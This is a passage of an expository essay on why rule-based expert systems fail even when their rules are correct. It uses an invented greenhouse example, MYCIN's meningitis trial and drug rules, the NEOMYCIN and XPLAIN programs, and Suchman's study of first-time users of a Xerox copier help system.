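# Why rule-based expert systems fail when their rules are correct

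## What a rule-based expert system is and what makes its rules correct

A rule-based expert system is a computer program that gives advice or makes decisions by applying if-then rules that its builders took from specialists, such as physicians, repair technicians or production engineers. Each rule records part of how a specialist works. A technician's rule might be "if the pump runs hot and the filter is clean, suspect the bearing." Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues at Stanford University began this line of work in the mid-1960s with Dendral, which inferred the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. In the 1970s MYCIN, also from Stanford, advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections, and many later systems were modeled on it. Companies adopted the technique in the 1980s. For example, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used a system called XCON to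 check and complete customers' orders. The name "expert system" went out of fashion in the 1990s, but businesses and hospitals still run software that works by fixed if-then rules.

People were already asking why some expert systems disappointed their owners in 1985, when M. Z. Bell published *Why Expert Systems Fail* in the Journal of the Operational Research Society. One explanation is that some of the rules were wrong, as some no doubt were. But a system can also do harm or fall out of use when a competent specialist would approve every rule in it. Whether that is a contradiction depends on what a rule contains and what it leaves out.

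### Rules and the engine that applies them

The builders of an expert system store its rules in a rule base, separate from the inference engine, which is the program that selects the rules that apply to a case and draws their conclusions. So they can add or correct a rule without rewriting the engine.

Take an invented program that waters a bed in a greenhouse. It has three rules.

- Rule A: if soil moisture is below 20%, then the bed is dry.
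- Rule B: if the bed is dry and the month is between March and September, then the bed needs water.
- Rule C: if the bed needs water, then open the valve for ten minutes.

The engine can work through these rules in either direction. In forward chaining, it starts from the facts. Suppose the moisture is 18% and the month is June. The engine compares those facts with the if-part of every rule. Rule A matches, so the engine adds the fact that the bed is dry. Rule B then matches, so it adds that the bed needs water. That makes rule C match, and the valve opens.

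In backward chaining, the engine starts from a question, here whether to open the valve, and looks for a rule that could settle it. Rule C would settle it if the bed needs water. Rule B would establish that the bed needs water if it is dry and the season is right, and rule A would establish that it is dry if the moisture is below 20%. No rule has a conclusion about moisture, so the engine prompts the user for it. If the user types 26%, the search ends and the engine never prompts for the month. MYCIN chained backward and XCON forward. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes both engines as simple and attributes the power of such programs to their rules. Backward chaining makes the program work like a questionnaire, so the user has to understand its questions.

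If the grower asks why the valve opened, the program can print the chain of rules, C because of B because of A, but not why the figure is 20%. The specialist who chose that figure presumably considered roots, wilting, the price of tomatoes and the cost of water, but the three rules include none of these. The causes and values that make a rule good are its justification, which builders do not usually store with the rule. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, called most expert systems shallow for a related reason: they reason in short chains and apply ready-made tactics where a deeper system would reason from first principles.

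Leaving out the justification also ties a rule to a single use. In the section *Common Sense Knowledge* of his lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy gives the example that two objects often make a noise when they collide. A person can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain a noise or to explain why there was none. An if-then rule, he wrote, holds the fact only as part of one particular procedure. Similarly, a greenhouse grower could use the same knowledge about tomato roots and water to get the largest crop or to find out how little water the plants can live on, but Rules A to C preserve only the first use.

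### What it means for a rule to be correct

Between March and September, the three rules reduce to one: if soil moisture is below 20%, water for ten minutes. That rule is correct or incorrect only once someone has specified what its terms mean, when it applies, and what goal it serves. A correct rule is one that competent specialists endorse for the conditions and purpose it was written for, and that the program applies as written, with "soil moisture" meaning what the specialist meant by it. Correctness depends on the setting as well as the rule, so a rule can become incorrect even if its text stays the same.

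In an invented example, the bed covers 10 square metres and the roots reach 30 centimetres down, which makes 3,000 litres of soil. Moisture is water as a percentage of soil volume. The valve delivers 12 litres a minute, so ten minutes adds 120 litres, or 4 percentage points. The tomatoes draw 60 litres a day, or 2 points. The moisture therefore falls to 20%, rises to about 24% after watering, and returns to 20% two days later. The tomatoes wilt below 12%, so the margin is comfortable, and the grower wants the largest crop. The rule is correct for that bed and that aim.

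A new assistant takes over, and the program asks for the soil moisture in per cent. The assistant's gauge has two scales, and the assistant reads the one that shows moisture as a percentage of the most water the soil can hold. This soil holds at most 40% water by volume, so when the true moisture has dropped to 12%, the assistant reads and types 30. Since 30 is not below 20, the valve stays shut. At 2 points a day, the plants reach the wilting point four days after the latest time they should have been watered, and the typed number will not fall below 20 until the true moisture is under 8%. The gauge is accurate and the assistant has reported its reading correctly. This is an example of misinterpretation, in which a person takes the system's question, instruction or silence to mean something other than what its rules assume.

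Suppose the careful grower is back in charge and replaces the tomatoes with lavender, whose roots rot in soil that stays above 15% moisture. The program still holds the bed between 20% and 24%, so the lavender dies. Everyone has read the gauge properly and the aim is still a large, healthy crop, but the plant has changed and the rule has no condition for the type of plant. This is a changed scenario, meaning that the case, the equipment, the data or the surroundings differ from those the rule was written for.

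Finally, suppose a drought makes water scarce for the tomatoes. Over a 100-day season, the 20% rule uses 6,000 litres of water and yields 100 kilograms of fruit, while watering at 14% would use 4,500 litres and yield 90 kilograms. A grower who wants the most fruit should keep the 20% rule, but one who wants the most fruit per litre should drop it, because it uses 60 litres per kilogram and watering at 14% would use 50. This is a shifted goal, meaning that the rule was written for a different purpose from the one it now has to serve. It is the easiest of these failures to overlook because the plants look healthy, with no wilting or rot.

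No one could tell these cases from normal operation by reading the program's records, because in each case the engine compared a number with 20 and did what the rule prescribes. But the repairs differ. Fixing the misread gauge requires a better question or a better-trained assistant, fixing the lavender case requires a new condition, and fixing the drought case requires a new threshold.

### Where the known limits of expert systems come in

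Researchers had names for several weaknesses of knowledge-based systems by the 1980s, and these bear on the greenhouse failures unequally.

One difficulty is eliciting knowledge, because specialists do not hold their rules in a form that a programmer can copy down. Lenat and Feigenbaum described how builders get round this by having experts correct the mistakes of a half-finished program, so that most of the rules come from those corrections. The method works, but it misses any condition that never varied during testing, because that condition never caused a mistake for the experts to correct. If every bed in the trial greenhouse held tomatoes, the rules would never mention tomatoes. Elicitation therefore causes trouble mainly when the system is used in conditions that differ from those in testing.

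Specialists tend not to state what familiar terms mean, which also leads to misinterpretation. Whitley (1990), in *Embedding expert systems in semi-formal domains*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, blamed such trouble on natural language and on tacit knowledge, the skill people use but cannot put into words. He treated different interpretations of the same name as a persistent problem, with the word "race" as one example, and modelled the kinds of confusion that arise between a user and a machine. Interviews may also miss the expert's sense of when not to apply a rule, so a rule base may well contain the rules without that judgement. Fox (1990), in *Safe expert systems*, drew on research by the psychologist Shanteau, who found that good expert decision makers know when to make exceptions to general rules and which decisions to leave alone.

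Brittleness is a sharp drop in performance just outside the range a system was built for, with no warning from the system. McCarthy called expert systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations. Lenat and Feigenbaum pictured a high plateau of competence with a precipice at its edge. They thought human experts also have an edge, but with a wider plateau and a gentler slope. Their example is a program that schedules the machines on a factory floor. If someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people would see that the machine can still mill a very large part but not a small one that might drop through the hole. A typical expert system would have only one level of detail built in, recording just that the machine is there, so it could not adapt to the damage.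 Bobrow and colleagues gave part of the reason, which is that such systems often hold their knowledge without any statement of where it stops applying. Brittleness describes how the program behaves in the changed scenario. It has little to do with the misread gauge, because that case lay well inside the program's range.

The qualification problem, which McCarthy named, is that any practical rule has more exceptions than its author can list. The rule "water for ten minutes" has exceptions if the hose has split, the tank holds brine, a technician is repairing the wiring beneath the bed, or the crop is lavender. Each exception is easy to add once somebody has thought of it, but the list has no natural end, so even a specialist with unlimited patience, interviewed by a perfect programmer, would leave changed scenarios uncovered. Shifted goals are part of the same problem, because "unless water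 has become scarce" is another unlisted exception.

The remaining weakness is in how builders check their work. They verify a system by checking that it was built as specified, and validate it by checking that the specification serves the need. The greenhouse program would pass verification at any time, and it would have passed validation when the grower first ran it, with tomatoes in the bed and plenty of water in the tank. But it was not validated again after the drought. This is the limit that matters most for shifted goals, because the need can change while the specification stays the same. Testing can also miss misinterpretation when the builders run the tests themselves, since they already know which scale the question refers to.

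Rushby (1988), in *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*, added that for many systems, how badly they can fail matters more than how well they work. He meant systems where the harm from certain failures far outweighs the benefit of normal operation. He noted that even for conventional software, people still disputed whether the best techniques for assessing how well a system works are also the best for assessing how badly it can fail. The greenhouse program would score excellently in a thousand trial runs with tomatoes, but those runs would not show how it handles lavender.

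### The objection that such rules are simply incorrect

A sceptic can say that the rules described here are just bad rules. "If soil moisture is below 20%, water for ten minutes" reads as a general claim about what to do, and lavender is a counterexample, so the claim is false. The right rule was always "if the crop is tomatoes, and the aim is the largest yield, and soil moisture by volume is below 20%, water for ten minutes". On this view, expert systems fail when their knowledge is incomplete, and incomplete knowledge is one kind of incorrect knowledge, so there is no puzzle about why correct rules fail.

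The objection is reasonable for changed scenarios, since the rule does need another condition once lavender is in the bed. The objection can also cover changed goals, because the goal can always be moved into the if-part, as in the sceptic's longer rule. But by this standard the longer rule is incorrect too, because the hose may have split. The qualification problem guarantees that every rule a specialist has ever given is missing something, so the standard makes all of them incorrect and doesn't help anyone decide which ones to fix.

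Bobrow and colleagues report that the group maintaining XCON sorted the problems users reported into five classes: wrong descriptions of components, incorrect configuration knowledge, incomplete configuration knowledge, errors in the input data, and confusion on the part of the person reporting. Someone was responsible for fixing each class except confusion, which was treated as essentially no problem. A sceptic could still call both incorrect and incomplete knowledge errors, but the separate classes show that the distinction was useful to the people making repairs. When a user has misunderstood the system, the rule base may not need fixing, so an organisation that looks for faults only there will close the report without addressing the misunderstanding.

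The objection is also weakest when the failure comes from misinterpretation. Adding "by volume" to the rule clarifies it for someone who reads the rule, but the assistant sees only a question on a screen and could misread a longer question too. No condition in the if-part can guarantee that the person supplying the fact has understood the condition.

The opposite danger is that builders could use the relative definition to excuse any failure, by claiming after an accident that the rule was correct for some other conditions that happened not to hold. Calling a rule correct therefore requires evidence from before the failure, either a record or at least a credible reconstruction of what the specialists took the conditions and purpose to be when they endorsed it. A dose or threshold that competent specialists would have rejected at the time, for the cases it was meant for, is an ordinary mistake.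 Real cases are often less clear than the greenhouse example, and for some of them the evidence will not settle which kind of failure occurred.

### More knowledge, or a rule base that is never finished

What remains of the dispute is practical. If the missing conditions are only more knowledge, perhaps somebody can supply them.

Lenat and Feigenbaum started from the Knowledge Principle, that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can use. Their main example was Dendral. For one compound, with the formula C20H43N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 candidate structures. The rules of chemical valence cut these to 14,715,814. Rules for reading a mass spectrograph and the first principles of chemistry reduced the number to about a million, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left exactly one.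 Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that many useful tasks are narrow enough for a program with 50 to 1,000 rules to perform them as well as a competent practitioner.

To overcome brittleness, Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed giving expert systems more general knowledge. An engineer who faces an unfamiliar faulty circuit can draw on general electronics, experience with the same maker's other products, common knowledge about leaks in water pipes, and, as a last resort, switching the circuit off and on. Their Breadth Hypothesis held that intelligent performance often depends on falling back on more general knowledge in this way, or on drawing an analogy with a distant field. On this view, an expert system also needs the many things that people know but never bother to say. Lenat's CYC project set out to record these by hand. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and wrote down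 mostly what each writer had assumed the reader already knew. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected a significant gain from fewer than a million entries, which would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and a decade. One of the estimates behind the million, which they credited to Marvin Minsky, was based on a person forming four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood.

They called the evidence overwhelming for the Knowledge Principle, strong for the Breadth Hypothesis, and only moderate for the programme of research they built on the two. By 1995 Cyc had largely reached the intended scale. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported a person-century of effort since 1984, some 100,000 general concepts and about a million axioms entered by hand. The comparison is loose because axioms and the earlier "entries" are not quite the same unit. The project also aimed to build a program that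 fails gently at the edge of its range, and a count of axioms does not measure that.

Others doubted that a rule base could ever be complete, or designed their systems as if it could not. In 1985, Winograd, Davis, Dreyfus and Smith discussed how far expert systems could go, in a panel of that title at the main international conference on artificial intelligence. Bobrow and colleagues described Pride, a system at Xerox that helped engineers design the paper path inside copying machines. Its builders assumed that some design knowledge would be missing at every stage of its development, so they made it an assistant that checked designs against its constraints, suggested changes, and turned to the engineer for guidance when its own suggestions ran out. Whitley also planned for gaps in the rules. He built tools that let people inspect the justification for a question and explore the boundaries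 of the knowledge base, so that they could use their own skill where the rules fell short. McCarthy does not fit neatly into either camp. He agreed that programs lacked common sense and needed it, but he doubted that production rules could represent it adequately, which implies that adding more rules would not be enough.

The argument for more knowledge is strongest for changed scenarios. A greenhouse program with many facts about plants might well avoid treating lavender as tomatoes, if somebody tells it or it can detect that the crop has changed. The argument is weaker for misinterpretation, although Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that knowledge of the user and of ordinary conversation would make the dialogues of their day less rigid. It is weakest for shifted goals, because no number of facts about soil and roots determines whether the owner now cares more about fruit or about water.

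Fox addressed that gap in 1990, when worry about errors by expert systems had reached British television and a report from a group chaired by Margaret Boden had called for limits on unsupervised systems in safety-critical work. He observed that in many automatic systems the problem can change as well as the available information, so a decision support system must be able to alter its decision goals as circumstances develop. It should recognise that a decision is needed, identify what kind of decision it is, choose a strategy, formulate the options, and revise any of these when new information arrives. It should also let people inspect what the decision is supposed to achieve and what justifies the current way of making it.

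For the greenhouse, this would mean storing the current aim and the relation between moisture, water use and crop, both of which rules A to C omit. Instead of following a fixed rule of 20%, the program would work out the figure from the aim, getting 20% for fruit and 14% for fruit per litre. Fox offered requirements but no method for meeting them, and he conceded that classical decision theory gave little guidance on how to do so. He wanted a system that could start these revisions on its own and a skilled supervisor who could overrule it wherever that was practical. He did not settle which of the two should notice the drought first.

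## MYCIN: sound drug rules without the reasons behind them

The Stanford team behind MYCIN wrote its rules for choosing antibiotics first for bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) and then for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. In both diseases, physicians often have to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the organism, so they usually cover the most likely organisms and the most dangerous ones. MYCIN did the same. It had a list of 120 organisms, collected evidence for and against them, and selected drugs for those with enough support, allowing for factors such as the patient's age and allergies.

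A physician entered the evidence at a keyboard, usually by answering 50 or 60 questions. In *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, for example, the program prompts for symptoms such as persistent headache, and then separately for signs a physician has observed, such as a stiff neck or seizures. The original system had 200 rules, according to *Details of the Consultation System*. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book on the project, reports that the final system had 450 rules and about 1,000 additional facts in tables.

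### A rule and its certainty factors

Rule 543 concerns patients who take corticosteroids, drugs that weaken the body's defences against infection. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, analysed it in detail as a member of the MYCIN team. It has four conditions:

- the infection that needs treatment is meningitis;
- the evidence is only circumstantial, meaning that it comes from the patient's situation and not from an organism seen in the laboratory;
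- the infection is bacterial;
- the patient is receiving corticosteroids.

If all four hold, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

The numbers are certainty factors. The team obtained them by asking specialists how much more strongly they believed a conclusion once they knew that the conditions held. If belief were simply probability, the factor that evidence e lends to a conclusion h would be roughly

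CF = (P(h given e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

which is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. In an invented case, a physician gives *E. coli* a 10% chance before learning about the steroids and a 46% chance afterwards. Belief has risen by 36 points out of a possible 90, so the factor is 0.4. When two rules favoured the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x). Two weak rules at 0.1 each therefore gave 0.19, just short of the 0.2 that a conclusion needed for MYCIN to take it further. The team had added this cut-off to spare users questions about faint possibilities, but rule writers then sometimes set their factors with the cut-off in mind.

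The certainty factors specialists assigned reflected both how likely an organism was and how risky it would be to leave it untreated. The team came to regard them as measures of importance rather than of probability. The 0.4 for *E. coli* therefore mixes a medical finding with a judgement about which mistakes matter, and nobody can separate the two by looking at the number. If a hospital later became more worried about overprescribing, its staff could not tell from the number how far to lower it.

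### The blinded evaluation

The best evidence that the rules were good is a trial of the meningitis advice, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The ten had to include at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial infection. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each proposed a treatment for every case, based on a written summary of the facts known before treatment began. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

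Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
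|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's 52 ratings come to 65%, against an average of 55.5% for the faculty. Like MYCIN, the county hospital's physicians never missed a treatable organism, but they did so by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. In the three cases where MYCIN did not get approval from a majority of evaluators, it had prescribed penicillin alone. The evaluators split evenly in one of those cases because four had also chosen penicillin alone and the other four wanted a second drug with it.

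Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases is a small number, and MYCIN and the best faculty member differed by only two ratings out of 80. The result supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists, but not that it prescribed better. That is enough to call the rules correct, because outside experts objected to the program's advice no more often than to their colleagues'. But the trial tested the rules only under the conditions and for the purpose they were written for. Every patient had meningitis, and the only task was to choose drugs. The facts came from a prepared summary, so the ratings do not measure how well a busy physician would have understood the program's questions.

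MYCIN was never used on the wards. Its team had planned to test it there but retired the infectious-disease rules in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* attributes this to the cost of suitable computers, the narrow range of diseases it covered, and a dialogue that required a lot of typing and did not let physicians volunteer the facts they thought important. The team had expected doctors to adopt a program that solved a real problem well, and later called that expectation naive. MYCIN's advice therefore had no chance to harm a patient, and its analysts worked out the following examples of harm on paper or at the terminal.

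### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules for prescribing to children reads: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Clancey reconstructed the reasoning behind it as a chain:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds in the growing bones, a process known as chelation.
3. The teeth discolour.
4. This is an unwanted change to the body.
5. Therefore the physician should not give the drug.

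The rule goes straight from the child's age to the prohibition, without the steps that connect them. Rule writers could attach a note giving a rule's author, justification and references to the literature, but the program only printed these notes as text and could not reason with them.

The rule's writers had good reasons to leave the chain out. Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct, or explained it so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they went through in practice. The steps from the drug to the teeth are the same for every young child, so an expert gains nothing by repeating them. A full explanation also has no obvious place to stop. Why people dislike black teeth needs no explanation, but explaining how tetracycline binds in bone soon requires explaining chemical bonds.

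The causal chain is useful when the rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose a six-year-old has an infection that could be fatal, and tetracycline is the drug most likely to stop it. A physician who knows the reason for the rule can deliberately break it, because the drug's binding in the bones and darkening of the teeth are a small harm compared with the child's death. MYCIN could not make that comparison. Its rule excludes tetracycline for any patient under eight, whether the infection is mild or deadly.

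The rule's writers presumably had ordinary cases in mind, in which another drug would work. They could have added an exception for deadly infections, but practical rules have more exceptions than anyone can list. A physician who understands the reason for the rule can handle some of the unlisted exceptions, and can also see that the age limit is only a stand-in for growing bone.

The same kind of understanding helps when circumstances change. Clancey recalled cases of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by the fungus *Coccidioides*. People were normally exposed to it only if they traveled to the San Joaquin Valley, but these patients had been exposed without making the trip. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the fungus to the Bay Area. A specialist can make sense of this because the disease works as before and only the route to the patient is new. A rule that linked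 the disease to a trip to the valley would have left out why the trip mattered, which is that it exposed people to the fungus.

### McCarthy's cholera patient

McCarthy described a case in which MYCIN recommends a sound drug treatment but the patient would probably die. If the user reports cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. He accepted that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria. But cholera damages the intestines, and the resulting loss of fluid would most likely kill the patient long before the two weeks were up.

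The doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules also left out part of their reasoning. They had considered what treatments do to patients, as McCarthy noted in *Common Sense Knowledge*, but the program did not predict the course of a treatment. It had information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but none about illness or death. This gap would have been hard to fill. McCarthy considered it a major unsolved problem to represent events that happen at the same time, such as the drug killing the bacteria while the patient loses fluid.

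MYCIN had some checks on its range. If a user typed the name of a bacterium missing from its list, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it replied "unrecognized response". At one stage of development it also printed a notice that it could treat bacteraemia, meningitis and cystitis, and would treat any other infection like bacteraemia. But a case could use words MYCIN recognised and still make no sense. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, McCarthy once entered a culture of amniotic fluid from a male patient, and the program accepted it.

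McCarthy himself gave the obvious defence of MYCIN, that a physician will presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and will look elsewhere for how to do it. When he asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell the program to doctors, some said yes, if someone kept it up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near ready because it contained no knowledge of its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that this harsher opinion came partly from programmers' habit of taking their users for idiots. In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the same lecture, a questioner argued that at least two of the program, the physician and the patient need common sense for the patient to be safe. McCarthy answered that the physician is supposed to supply it, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed any as well.

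The defence works well for cholera, because any physician would notice the diarrhoea, but it is weaker when the missing knowledge is specialised. Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN could be most valuable to practising physicians with limited experience of particular infections, and those physicians are also the least likely to know what its rules leave out. If MYCIN's advice didn't include further treatment, they might assume that none was needed. Later experiments with flight planners and blood-bank staff tested whether people notice when a system gives advice on cases outside its range.

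### Teaching students from the rules

The missing reasons became a problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The plan looked straightforward because the rules came from experts, and MYCIN could already print them in English and explain why it asked a question.

Those explanations stopped at the rules. In one consultation, MYCIN prompts the user to say whether the patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences. A user who types WHY learns that the answer will help to determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings the reply that this bears on whether the patient has received corticosteroids. A third brings up Rule 543, and the user can get no further. Steroids matter because they impair the immune response, so that bacteria which normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection, but MYCIN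 had no record of this. Its rule base did not state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

The rules also did not show what each condition was for. One rule has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is circumstantial, the infection is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. When all five hold, the rule gives evidence for pneumococcus (0.3) and *E. coli* (0.2). The conditions about the infection and the evidence mainly set the context and control the order in which the program pursues its goals. The age condition keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. It rests on a social assumption, and as a side effect the rule does not apply to a 16-year-old alcoholic. A student could easily take all five conditions for medical facts of the same kind.

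Students also could not learn from MYCIN what to ask first. A physician chooses the next question with a hypothesis in mind, but MYCIN might raise alcoholism before steroids merely because someone had entered the alcoholism rule earlier. GUIDON did manage some meaningful tutorial dialogues, but the team had assumed that a rule base good enough to solve problems would be good enough to teach from, and *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that the assumption was false. The team declined to publish the rules as a reference for doctors and students for much the same reason. The rules were as accurate as ever, but the goal had shifted from choosing drugs to teaching, and students needed the parts that the team could leave out when the rules only had to choose drugs.

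### Who can change a rule

Anyone who wants to alter a rule needs those parts too. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, reported that people who had not written MYCIN's rules found them difficult to modify. A rule about protein in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord shows why. It divides the protein level into five ranges and gives each its own set of certainty factors. A level below 41, for instance, counts as evidence of 0.7 for a viral infection and 0.5 against a bacterial one. A physician new to the project would be rash to change any of these figures without knowing why they were correct. Yet an expert could summarise the pattern in a sentence: low protein suggests a viral infection, and high protein suggests a bacterial or fungal infection or tuberculosis. The underlying reason is that infection of the surrounding membranes stimulates protein production.

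The meaning of a term could also change. The "significance" of a laboratory culture came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination. Because the program still gave correct answers, its developers didn't have to separate the two meanings, but the vagueness made the rules harder for anyone else to understand and change.

The team handled disagreements among its experts by making one person responsible for keeping the rule base consistent. This helps only while that person is available. When Clancey and his colleagues reorganised the rules, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the rules and their conditions were for. A hospital that had bought the program would probably have had no authors to consult, so it could have edited any rule but only guessed at the consequences.

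### Storing the reasons

The reorganised program, NEOMYCIN, separated medical knowledge from the strategy for using it. MYCIN had allowed rules about strategy, but only specific ones. For a pelvic abscess, one such rule gave priority to rules about a particular family of bacteria, without stating the underlying principle of considering common causes first. NEOMYCIN stated its strategies in general terms, such as pursuing unusual causes if there are any, and kept a separate classification to show which causes of bacterial meningitis are unusual. It also checked whether a patient was a compromised host before considering particular blood counts, as an efficient physician would.

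Clancey tried a different addition to MYCIN, a program that explained each of the system's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis by its place in the usual course of an infection. In that course, an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For alcoholism, the program printed that organisms from the mouth and throat can get into an alcoholic's lungs, and that the patient is more susceptible to infection. Repeatedly asking MYCIN WHY had not produced this kind of explanation.

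William Swartout at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology went further with XPLAIN, which he described in 1983. He supplied a model of causes and a set of treatment principles, and XPLAIN generated the advice program from them, recording how it derived each part. His example was a program for setting doses of digitalis, a heart drug. If a physician asked why the program prompted for the patient's calcium level, XPLAIN could explain that high calcium and digitalis both raise the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, so a patient with high calcium should get less of the drug.

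These programs gave better explanations, and NEOMYCIN's organisation promised easier maintenance, but they still could not break a rule as a physician could. Clancey compared NEOMYCIN with several other systems and found that none of them represented the causal models or studies that justified its medical rules. NEOMYCIN made its strategy explicit but lacked these reasons. XPLAIN used such reasons to build an advice program and explain it, but the resulting program still followed fixed steps when advising on a patient.

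Clancey argued against replacing the rules with direct reasoning from causes in ordinary diagnosis. A physician usually cannot observe an organism entering the body, so they infer the route from the diagnosis. Experts go quickly from signs to likely diseases, and turn to the mechanism when something is puzzling or when they want to check that everything fits. Clancey therefore wanted reasons stored alongside the rules, even though the two would overlap. He conceded that this could burden experts by making them classify their own knowledge. A stored reason can also be wrong when the rule is right. Medical students long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose to help them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but the sign is still useful.

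Even an accurate chain for tetracycline would not have been enough for MYCIN to treat the dying child, because the chain ends in an unwanted change to the body without indicating how unwanted it is. The program would also have needed a chain from the infection to death and a way to compare the two outcomes. Knowing that death is worse than discoloured teeth is not enough, because the usual choice is between a small extra chance of death and a large chance of discoloured teeth. The MYCIN team could in principle have recorded probabilities and values separately, but it mixed them in the program's certainty factors because separating them would have taken more precision than the infectious-disease experts were willing or able to supply.

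## Photocopier users and repair technicians who misread correct instructions

Unlike anyone in the trial of MYCIN's meningitis rules, users of a photocopier at Xerox and of a fault-finding program for repair technicians had to decide what the systems' questions meant. Researchers watched how they went wrong.

Xerox's copiers had more functions than customers could use. *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) explains that the extra functions give customers no reason to buy a machine if they can manage only three or four and a competitor's copier has the same ones. Xerox first tried more detailed instructions, but these risked overwhelming people. The company then tried an expert help system, a computer attached to the copier that would give users each instruction when they needed it. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), an anthropology thesis written at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, examined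 what happened when people first used this system.

### How the help system followed its users

The system showed its instructions on a video display and began with a form. Users entered whether the original was a bound document, how many copies they wanted, whether the copies should be two-sided, and so on. The program used these answers to select a plan, a series of steps for that kind of job. The designers assumed that anyone following the instructions was carrying out the plan.

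The program received users' selections on the display and signals from some sensors, which registered events such as someone closing a cover or putting paper in a tray. It had no access to what users said to each other or looked at. The designers therefore ended each set of instructions with an action that a sensor could detect, and that action brought up the next display. There might be no sensor for the earlier actions on the same display, so a user could get one of them wrong and the next display would still appear.

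The copier needed loose sheets to make two-sided copies. Someone with a bound journal first had to make a loose master copy, using a part of the machine with the label "Bound Document Aid". The plan for that stage had six steps:

1. Set the control panel.
2. Instruct the user to pull a latch and raise the document handler, the large unit over the glass.
3. Instruct the user to place the original on the glass and slide the document cover over it.
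4. Get the copier ready.
5. Prompt the user to press Start, provided that the panel is set, the handler is up, the cover is closed and the copier is ready.
6. Complete the printing.

The program worked backward through these steps, much as MYCIN did from a question. It checked whether the last step was done, then looked for the first requirement that the copier's state did not meet, and displayed the instruction for meeting it. This worked well in one session, when two users repeated a job at a reduced size with the journal still on the glass and the cover still closed. The program skipped the instructions for placing the journal and went straight to the Start button, as one of the users had predicted. It relied only on the closed cover, since it had no record of the earlier job and no sensor for a document on the glass.

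Suchman videotaped first-time users because the designers meant the system to be self-explanatory. Some worked in pairs, which she encouraged because two people sharing a task have to tell each other what they think is going on. She chose jobs that had given new users trouble in real offices and left people to do them without help. Her transcripts have four columns. Two show what the users did, separating actions the machine could detect from those it couldn't. The other two show the machine's response and the designer's reason for it.

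### Four copies of the first page

One pair wanted four copies of an unbound document of several pages. The copier could feed a whole stack of sheets automatically, and the display showed an instruction to put all the originals in the handler with the first page on top, but the pair put in only one page. Earlier copiers had taken pages one at a time, and Suchman found no evidence that this pair consulted the instruction. The table shows what happened next.

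| What the users did | What they meant by it | What the copier registered | What the display showed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put page 1 in the handler | Copy the first page | A document in the handler | Press Start |
| Pressed Start | Make four copies of page 1 | Start pressed, four copies delivered | Copies made; remove the originals |
| Took out page 1 | Make room for page 2 | An empty handler | Remove the copies |
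| Put in page 2 | Begin the next page | A document in the handler | Remove the originals |

The work then stopped because the user had loaded her second page and was waiting for the Start button, while the program required an empty handler before it could finish the job. When she read the instruction to remove the original, she decided she had already done so, because she had moved the first page to make room for the second.

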